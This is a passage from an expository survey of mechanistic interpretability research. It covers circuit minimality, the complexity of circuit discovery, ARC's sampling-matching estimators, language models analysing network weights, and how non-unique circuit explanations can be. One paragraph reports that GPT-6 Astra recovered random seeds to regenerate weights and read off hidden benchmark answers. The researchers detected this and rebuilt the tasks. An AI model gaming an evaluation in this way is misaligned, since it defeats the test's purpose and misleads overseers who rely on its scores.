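The nodes $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, and $v_6$ is always 0, so the output is always $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful here if it also outputs $x_2$ for all four inputs.

- *Quasi-minimal*: removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit. The set $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$ qualifies because it fails without $v_1$.
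- *Locally minimal*: removing any single component breaks it. The set $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ qualifies, although removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does no harm.
- *Subset-minimal*: removing any component or combination of components breaks it. The set $\{v_2, v_4\}$ qualifies, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$ and neither node is enough alone.
- *Cardinally minimal*: no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components. Only $\{v_1\}$ qualifies.

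Quasi-minimality is a very weak condition. Even the full six-node network satisfies it, because the network fails without $v_1$. The cardinally minimal circuit, $v_1$ alone, gives the right output, but someone who knew only about $v_1$ could not predict what happens when $v_2$ breaks.

A search that starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time can drop $v_6$, but then gets stuck at $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$, where removing any single node changes the output. It gets stuck because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as adding $v_2$ to $\{v_1\}$ does. Real circuits can behave similarly. When Wang and colleagues added the negative and backup heads to their simpler IOI circuit, its output moved further from the model's.

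Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components never breaks a circuit, removing components one at a time always leads to a subset-minimal circuit. They also show that this condition holds when the circuit is required to be both input-robust and patching-robust, the region for patched values includes the region for inputs, and any mixture of allowed activations is also allowed. A faithful circuit then works whatever allowed values the outside components take, so it still works when one of them is added and computes its own value.

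Under the same condition, Hadad and colleagues can put a lower limit on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. A set of components is indispensable if every faithful circuit must include at least one of its members. The smallest collection that contains a member of every indispensable set is a smallest faithful circuit. They searched only for indispensable sets of up to three components, which is enough for a lower limit. In some runs the one-at-a-time search found a circuit whose size equals this limit, which proves that no faithful circuit is smaller.

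### How hard it is to find a small circuit

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets of heads, too many to try them all. The number of possible sets of neurons is far larger. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask whether any method could avoid an exhaustive search. They prove their results for MLPs, treating each neuron as a component.

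Deciding whether some circuit with at most $u$ neurons gives the same output as the network on one particular input is NP-complete. An analyst can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but unless P = NP, no method can find one in every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Deciding whether some such circuit matches the network on *all* inputs is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^p$. This problem is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may require an enormous search.

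Under standard assumptions, no fast method can even guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest, in percentage terms, as the analyst likes. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. An earlier paper, *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020), showed that in abstract neural circuits, even finding an approximately smallest circuit of a certain kind is extremely hard. Adolfi and colleagues consider such abstract models too general to settle the question for artificial networks.

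Quasi-minimal circuits for a single input are easy to find by binary search. In GPT-2 small, one would list all 144 heads and ablate the first half, then ablate more of the list if the behaviour survived or restore some if it did not. About eight tests would find a point where ablating one more head breaks the behaviour. That head and those after it in the list form a quasi-minimal circuit, but dozens of them may contribute nothing.

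Adolfi and colleagues think this helps to explain the mixed results of automatic circuit discovery. Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm removes components one at a time and runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, but these may contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs. Researchers have seen both problems in practice. The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because a badly chosen metric or ablation method could cause the same problems.

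Worst-case hardness means that no fast method works on every network. A fast method could still work on trained networks if training produces structure that makes small circuits easy to find, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that it doesn't. The results also apply to searches among a transformer's neurons, because transformers contain MLPs, but they don't directly cover searches among whole attention heads.

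NP-complete problems are also often manageable in practice. Engineers routinely solve large instances of satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, and Adolfi and colleagues show that analysts could translate the search for a small single-input circuit into that problem. Faster approximate methods also keep appearing. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. Such methods can be fast because they don't have to find the smallest circuit every time.

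A short explanation may exist even when it is hard to find. A researcher may guess the right mechanism from a few examples, as people did for the max-of-four models, and then only need to check it. For a general network, checking the mechanism on all inputs may take as long as brute force, but a compact proof can be much faster when the researcher understands enough of the network's structure.

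## Predicting behaviour from the weights without sampling

A compact proof has to allow for the worst combination of small errors, whereas an estimate of a model's average behaviour can assume that unrelated errors mostly cancel. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases a criterion for explanations on such estimates. Under this criterion, an explanation is good enough if an algorithm can use it to estimate the model's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. The estimate is called mechanistic because the algorithm has to deduce it from the model's structure.

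ARC is mainly concerned with rare catastrophic outputs. If one in a billion of a model's outputs is catastrophic, a million random tests will almost certainly produce none of them.

### Three conditions and a shared input

Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

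$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Finding this by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million, and a structural analysis of each condition might reduce that further.

The answer depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, a catastrophe would be a trillion times more likely. ARC gives an example of how independence can fail. The formula $(x_1 \land x_2) \land (x_2 \land x_3)$ is true when three random bits are all 1, which happens one time in eight. Treating its two halves as independent would give ¼ × ¼, or one in sixteen. A good explanation has to include the fact that both halves use $x_2$.

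### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that explanations of this quality exist for every network. The conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, concerns a network $M_\theta$ whose input has two parts, a context $c$ and a remainder $x$:

- For every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, such that
- for all weights $\theta$ there is an explanation $\pi$, at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, such that
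- for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the estimator is mechanistic, takes about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and satisfies

$$\operatorname{avg}_c\,\big(g(c) - \mu(c)\big)^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon^2 \cdot \operatorname{avg}_c\,\sigma^2(c)$$

$g(c)$ is the estimator's answer for context $c$, and $\mu(c)$ and $\sigma^2(c)$ are the true average and variance of the network's output over random $x$. The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, the estimator gets about as much time as 100 runs of the network and must be at least as accurate as the average of 100 random outputs.

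ARC added the context because, in a first version without it, the explanation could simply state the network's average output and the estimator could repeat the number. A context of 100 random bits gives $2^{100}$ averages to predict, far too many for a short explanation to list, so the explanation has to contain information about the network that helps predict most of them. The principle requires accuracy only on average over contexts, because a context could be a complicated program for the network to execute, and the explanation, which has to be the same for every context, can't describe every possible program.

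### What "mechanistic" means

Random sampling already meets the requirements on time and error, so the principle would be trivial without the word "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of that word. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, gives the working rule that a mechanistic estimate must never rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to single neurons as well as to the whole model. An estimator may still pick inputs at random, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative.

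The rule has odd consequences. Suppose a network takes $n$ bits, and a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0. An estimator runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Anyone who used sampling would conclude that the average is about 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to return

$$\frac{100}{2^n}$$

because it has seen 100 outputs of 1 and still has no structural reason to expect anything but an average of 0 from the rest. For 20 bits, that is about 0.0001. If the network really does output 1 on every input, this estimate is terrible. ARC's answer is that such a network must have a short explanation for always giving 1, and the estimator may return 1 only when it has that explanation. The distinction resembles the one between measuring how often a coin lands heads and deducing the probability, as in Hempel's deductive-statistical explanations.

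A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could formally define mechanistic interpretability. The principle can't do that yet because "mechanistic" is one of its own conditions.

### Why a good explanation might always exist

ARC argues that if an average differs greatly from a sensible first guess, there is a reason. Suppose a crude analysis of a circuit with 100 input bits gives an average of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a gap too large to be chance. Parts of the circuit might share inputs, which an explanation can include. Or the output might depend only on the first 10 bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Nothing explains the 49%, but once the explanation has identified the 10 bits, the estimator can check all 1,024 cases. Detecting the gap by sampling would take about 10,000 runs.

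This is convincing for the two cases, but nobody has shown that every gap is of one kind or the other. An explanation might also exist but be impossible to find. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which another algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation in about the same time as the training takes. Part of the motivation comes from cryptography, where most researchers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, explaining them would require having followed the training that produced them.

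### Cumulant propagation

The clearest success so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of an MLP with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running the MLP on any of them.

The method is called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and computes those of each layer in turn, up to the output.

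For one neuron in the first layer, the calculation is short. Suppose the neuron adds 3 times one input to 4 times another, and the inputs are independent with average 0 and variance 1. The sum has average 0 and variance 9 + 16 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, which gives an average of

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.99$$

Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer exactly normal. The algorithm approximates the non-linear function with a polynomial and keeps only cumulants up to some order $K$. For wide networks, its squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the number of neurons in each layer.

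Running one input through a layer of width $n$ takes about $n^2$ multiplications, so sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reduces this to $n/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, a sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, and polynomial activations instead of ReLU. It describes how the time grows with width, so it doesn't guarantee a 256-fold speedup at width 256.

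In experiments with ReLU at that width, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These figures count arithmetic operations, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling.

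The results for rare events matter more for ARC's purpose. In one test, the algorithm estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, its typical error was below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would miss such an event 99 times out of 100, giving an estimated probability of zero.

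### Depth and training

In June 2026 ARC announced a public contest to improve on these algorithms. ARC predicted that the best possible method would avoid sampling, but the contest allowed any method. The first phase used random networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's forum post, reports that the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. To give cumulant methods a better chance, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, which closed on 17 October.

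These results show that no mechanistic algorithm has yet matched sampling at every depth, even for random networks. They don't refute the principle, since a better algorithm may exist.

In a wide random network, activations stay close to a normal distribution, so the low-order cumulants capture most of what matters. Trained networks are harder because training can make a few particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm cannot identify them. ARC hopes that an explanation could be used to identify the ones to track. In the 2026 account, the researcher concedes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of supplying structure in this way, and considers continued failure a "huge red flag". Wu and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that, given a record of the training, mechanistic estimates can match any other kind. If so, it should be possible to estimate, without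 running any games, how often one chess-playing network would beat another.

### Language models that work from weights

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that a general-purpose language model can read, write and edit a small network's weights without training the network. They called this weight-space programming. It doesn't follow ARC's principle, but some of it involves predicting the network's behaviour without running it.

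In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 1,461 problems about small networks. The model could write analysis programs and run each network up to 50 times, but could not simulate a network in its own code. It solved 1,218 problems, 570 of them without running the network. It also made no runs in 163 of its 243 failures. Its success rate was therefore 78% without runs and 89% with them, though the comparison is rough because the two groups contained different problems.

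One problem that GPT-6 Astra solved involves a recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself at every step. The network has 23 neurons and four outputs, and the task is to find exactly how many steps pass before each output starts to repeat. The answer can exceed ten trillion, but a permitted run covers only 1,024 steps. GPT-6 Astra rescaled the weights to whole numbers and found that pairs of neurons act as counters, each returning to zero after a fixed number of steps. Other neurons fire only when several counters reach particular values at the same time.

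This turns the problem into arithmetic with remainders. Suppose one counter reaches its value at steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, and another at steps 3, 9, 15 and so on. They coincide at step 9 and every 12 steps after that, because 12 is the least common multiple of 4 and 6. If the first counter reached its value only at even steps and the second only at odd ones, they would never coincide, and waiting for a coincidence in a simulation could not establish this. In one of the networks, two counters with periods of 152 and 428 steps coincide every 16,264 steps, which drives a chain of four more counters. These multiply the interval by 488, 234, 66 and 220 in turn, so the last output repeats only every 26,966,815,349,760 steps. GPT-6 Astra solved all 20 problems of this type without running any of the networks.

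However, a program had written the weights of these networks, and Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani found no failures on any network built that way. Of the 243 failures, 241 involved weights that came from training. Reading a network that a language model wrote is similarly closer to reading code than to interpreting a trained model. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) calls such networks "programs in network form" and finds that 99% of the weights are exactly zero in 21 transformers that language models wrote for language tasks in earlier work.

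GPT-6 Astra had some success with trained networks. It succeeded in all 50 attempts to shrink a photograph classifier without seeing any photographs. It usually treated the activations as normally distributed and calculated how they vary together after ReLU, using a special case of the formula behind cumulant propagation. The classifier had stored averages and variances during training, which helped. GPT-6 Astra failed in all 39 attempts that required it to invent those statistics or carry the calculation through many layers. Depth and training also limit ARC's method.

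Other failures came from assumptions that the model never checked. In one task, it had to merge pairs of similar dog or cat breeds into single classes by editing a classifier's last layer. In all ten attempts it averaged the two breeds' weights, or came close to doing so, and all ten failed. A photograph shows only one of the two breeds, so averaging lowers the merged class's score and lets another class win. A few test runs might have exposed this mistake. Taking the larger of each pair of weights worked for eight of the ten networks.

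Newer models are better at this. On 30 problems from the tasks that GPT-6 Astra had found hardest, GPT-6 Astra had solved 13 and GPT-6.2 Astra solved 29. Part of the gain could be luck, because the selection favoured problems on which the older model had done badly. The learned networks had at most about 400,000 parameters, so the results are only weak evidence about reading a large language model.

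### Auditing clinical prediction networks

A hospital that receives a prediction model without its training data might want to know what the model has learned. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks to predict which simulated patients with bleeding around the brain would die within a month. They planted a known relationship in some networks, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high, and asked GPT-6 Astra to find it.

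With the weights in its prompt and no tools, the model found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found the two-value relationship in only one of three runs. It could not do the arithmetic, so it approximated the network around one typical patient. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly describes reading weights without tools as "local arithmetic plus priors".

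With a calculator, the model found the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and never reported one in 21 runs on networks without it. It did just as well when the calculator hid the weights and only returned predictions for chosen patients. In another test, the training data had omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65, so the network underestimated their risk. GPT-6 Astra identified this group in all six runs with the calculator, including three in which the weights were hidden. A short script also found the group in under a second, though it put the age limit at 70. Liu and Yang had designed the script's search knowing what kind of group to look for.

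Experiments on inputs were enough for these networks, and using the weights added nothing measurable. But these networks were easy to study by experiment because they had at most 20 inputs, their outputs varied smoothly, and the mistreated group made up about 4% of patients. ARC argues for using the weights when events are too rare to find with any practical number of tests, and the audit included no such events.

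### Explanations that nobody can read

The explanation $\pi$ in ARC's principle may be as long as the network and just as hard to read. Lillicrap and Kording think understanding requires something compact, so by their standard such a $\pi$ would explain nothing. ARC accepts that no person would understand $\pi$, because it expects real networks to be too complex for anyone to understand fully and any explanation written for people to be partial. It wants a full explanation that an algorithm can use to compute an answer, such as the probability of a catastrophe, and people would receive only that answer.

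This is a good reply when someone already knows which number they want. It also distinguishes $\pi$ from an exact replay of the network, which gives one output at a time and only for inputs that someone has tried. But a readable explanation can lead researchers to questions they hadn't thought to ask. Researchers who knew only how often GPT-2 small gets the IOI task right would not have learned that the model mostly rules out a position rather than a name.

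A person can test the three-step IOI recipe, but ARC's principle doesn't require even the estimator to check that $\pi$ is true. ARC thinks some true explanations can't be checked with little computation. Suppose a training procedure tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most extreme average. An algorithm with access to the search can identify the network as a fluke, but it can't give a short proof. Allowing for verification would multiply the estimator's running time by roughly the number of parameters. ARC relies instead on accuracy averaged over many possible training runs, so the estimate for a particular network could still be badly wrong.

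The benchmark of Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gives a practical reason to want readable methods. In early versions of some tasks, GPT-6 Astra tried to recover the random seed behind a network's starting weights, and succeeded 15 times out of 25. In one case it then regenerated those weights and read off the hidden answers. The answers were right and would have passed on score alone, but the model's programs showed how it had got them, so Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded these cases and rebuilt the tasks. On one rebuilt task, which asked the model to name a classifier's shuffled outputs, it went from four successes in five attempts to none.

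## Uniqueness and agreement between analysts

Two analysts can explain the same behaviour in the same model differently, even if both explanations pass every test of faithfulness. One possible reason is that several explanations meet the criteria. Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one set of parameters fits the data. Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if no other satisfies the same criteria.

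The analysts' methods may also be unstable, so that a different seed, data set or setting gives a different result. Instability and non-identifiability can occur separately. A program that always returned the first valid circuit in alphabetical order would give every analyst the same circuit even if many were valid, while a noisy method could give them different circuits even if only one was valid.

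### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs, $a$ and $b$. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". The network is so small that a program can check every possible circuit in it.

They first ran every subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both its inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the analyst counts anything above 0.25 as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 0.75. An interpretation was valid only if the neurons in later layers also made sense as gates.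 Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where interchange interventions matched an algorithm perfectly. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. These mappings only sort activations into 0s and 1s, so the lack of a unique explanation doesn't depend on the complicated mappings that Sutter and colleagues studied.

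Some of these explanations differ only trivially, since a circuit with an idle neuron counts separately from the same circuit without it. But others attribute different algorithms to the same neurons. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

Larger networks had far more explanations. The median network had 38 circuit interpretations and 8 perfect mappings with two neurons in each hidden layer, and 910,000 interpretations and 3,700 mappings with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates did not change the number significantly further.

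In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently from such small networks, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

### Searching for a second circuit

Nobody can list every circuit in GPT-2 small, but researchers can find one and then look for another. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for IOI in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* by penalising their search for reusing edges. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared 96 edges, about twice as many as two random sets of the same sizes would. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence.

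Over 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Three of those edges are enough for 86.7% accuracy. They carry the tokens through the first MLP to the value input of one late attention head, and then to the output. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing two cut it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should call what they find *a* circuit for the task rather than *the* circuit.

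The three-edge circuit also shows why a circuit that works alone may reveal little about the intact model. Its attention head is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. With the head's query and key inputs set to zero, its attention scores don't depend on the tokens, so it attends to all of them equally. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the logit of "John" more. The circuit therefore probably works by counting names, which is much cruder than the method in the published explanation.

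The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how strict the criterion is. Chen and colleagues tried another search method and measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either (the Jaccard index). The least similar pair overlapped by 6.4% when circuits only had to select the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

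Chen and colleagues also prove that very different circuits can be faithful to the same behaviour. The model's output is roughly a sum of many small contributions from its edges, so different subsets of edges can have almost the same total. The proof assumes that the model is approximately linear around the inputs studied and that the right answer scores higher than the alternatives by a clear margin.

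### Separate groups of neurons

In a similar example from Goodfire's essay on readable neurons, a Qwen model answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answers "Simba" after researchers remove 18 neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied whether an effect like this needs the whole group of neurons.

The experiments used three smaller models and questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in the values they take on a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to the simpler question. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

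Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the model has two mechanisms, because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.5 logits and each of the 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 1. Any four neurons are then enough, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the lead is 7, it takes eight neurons, so any two sufficient sets must overlap. The results fit this picture. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. (Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data.)

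### Different edges, similar performance

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges do the same job. The task was to copy a token. For example, the model should output "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They applied Conmy and colleagues' search method to five Pythia models, using tokens from four frequency ranges in the training data, plus a mixture. They used three data samples for each model and token set, which gave 75 circuits.

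In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency range overlapped by 38.5% on average, and circuits for different ranges by 36.6%. Yet a circuit found on one sample did almost exactly as well on another sample from the same range. Edges that appeared for only one range improved performance on the other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization", because the circuits look specialised but their edges are useful for all ranges.

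However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer tokens had 92.1% accuracy on more common tokens, but circuits found with more common tokens had only 71.7% accuracy on rarer ones.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms by training small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling memorised pairs. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

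They also found that accuracy depends heavily on which edges a test keeps. Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges in the circuit. Node-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and about 97% at node level. The extra accuracy comes from edges that the search had removed. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues had found higher scores at edge level than at node level, so neither method always gives the higher score.

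### Changing the seed or the data

Analysts who use sparse autoencoders may start with different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

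The unstable features may matter less than we would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features are mostly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. Unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. They also reflect low-dimensional spaces that recur from run to run, although each run divides those spaces into features differently.

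High agreement between runs can also be an artifact of starting them from the same values. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives this explanation for the stability of an earlier design, the archetypal autoencoder. It also presents a change to training that makes features more stable across seeds.

Circuits also vary with the data. Edge attribution patching, a fast search method, uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect for each prompt, averages the estimates and keeps the highest-scoring edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the effects exactly in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For the gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An edge near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change.

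Méloux and colleagues made 100 new data sets for each task by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits found from these data sets overlapped by 56% on average. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 80%.

Changing the settings could have an even larger effect. On a task like completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", one combination of settings for a Llama model gave a circuit that overlapped by only 8.6% with the most typical circuit.

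But many of these circuits were not faithful. The resampled circuits gave a different answer from the model on 44% of prompts on average, and the Llama model's IOI circuits did so on at least 69%. Disagreement between unfaithful circuits is not evidence that several good explanations exist. Méloux and colleagues also note that better estimates or more data might remove some of the instability.

### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

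In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale considers what this instability would mean for regulation. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and gives people affected by some automated decisions a right to an explanation. Neither provision requires circuits, but a provider might offer a circuit as evidence. Mahale argues that such evidence is worth filing only if a second competent analyst would file something compatible.

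Mahale tested 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification (IOI) task, varying the search objective, ablation method, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt wording and seed. All the options came from published implementations. A fixed program then turned each resulting circuit into a short statement of where in the model it mostly lies and how large it is, such as "early layers, distributed".

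Just over half of the combinations produced no circuit that met the threshold rule. Among the other 7,561, two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses give statement $c$, this flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Mahale's filing criterion uses the share of analyses that give the commonest statement, $\pi^*$. With a tolerance of $\alpha$, a statement is fit to file only if

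$$\pi^* \ge 1-\alpha$$

Even with a tolerance of 20%, 80% of the analyses would have to produce the same statement. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from only 41.1% of them. The next most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%, and Mahale points out that the two contradict each other.

Much of this conflict is between very large and very small circuits. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, while the largest had 10,000, almost a third of the model's edges. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement. It must have been "early layers, distributed", because no other statement was common enough. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, so analysts would still disagree about the layers in more than a quarter of comparisons.

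Fixing the metric reduced the flip rate more than fixing any other single setting, but the rate was still 59.4%. Fixing the seed, which also fixed the sample of prompts, made almost no difference.

Mahale also compared the circuits with random sets of edges of the same sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random sets, so the searches find some real structure, even if the resulting statements are too unstable to file. With all sizes combined, the random sets seemed more consistent than the discovered circuits, with a flip rate of 67.7%. That comparison is misleading because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches essentially every component, so it always gives the same statement.

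The study covers one model and one task, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it by August 2026.

### Can the circuits replace one another?

The conflicting statements might only describe different circuits that do the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues think search methods sample from a set of such equivalent circuits. Mahale rejects this explanation for the IOI circuits because those circuits tended to fail on different sentences.

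Two of Mahale's circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, but unrelated circuits with similar accuracy would score nearly as high. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015.

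The two studies had very different designs:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying a token | IOI |
| Search method | Removing edges one at a time, with one threshold per model | Mostly edge attribution |
| What varied | Token frequency and data sample | Seven analytic settings |
| Circuit size | About 400 to 3,600 edges | 10 to 10,000 edges |
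| Main test | Accuracy on data from other conditions | Agreement on individual sentences |

Mahale's smallest circuits were about 51% accurate, close to chance, so they can't be interchangeable ways of doing the task. Their low accuracy doesn't fully explain the low kappa, though, since kappa was also below 0.05 for the largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate.

On individual examples, the circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues may not agree much better. Outside the smallest model, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. But average accuracy in those models ranged from 88% to 96%. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time and make unrelated errors will agree on

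$$0.88^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 79\%$$

of examples, and at 96% accuracy the figure is 92%. The observed agreement is therefore about what chance would produce.

The better evidence for a single copying mechanism comes from the transfer tests and from interchange interventions on the full models. In all but the smallest model, swapping activations between prompts from different frequency ranges gave the expected answer at least 94% of the time.

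Both studies could be right about their own circuits. Two circuits can have similar average accuracy even if one's mistakes poorly predict the other's. Repeating Mahale's comparison using only circuits that match the model closely could show how much disagreement remains among good explanations.

### Certified circuits

One remedy is to keep only the components that nearly every run selects. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete each example from the data set with probability $p$, run a search method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.95, a component is certified as part of the circuit if more than 95% of runs include it, and certified as outside if more than 95% exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out. It also allows for sampling error, so its guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence.

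The guarantee covers any combination of up to $r$ examples that someone adds, removes or replaces, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the settings for the main image experiments, $r$ is 1. With $p = 0.99$, $r$ is 59, but each run then uses only about 1% of the examples, so the data set has to be large.

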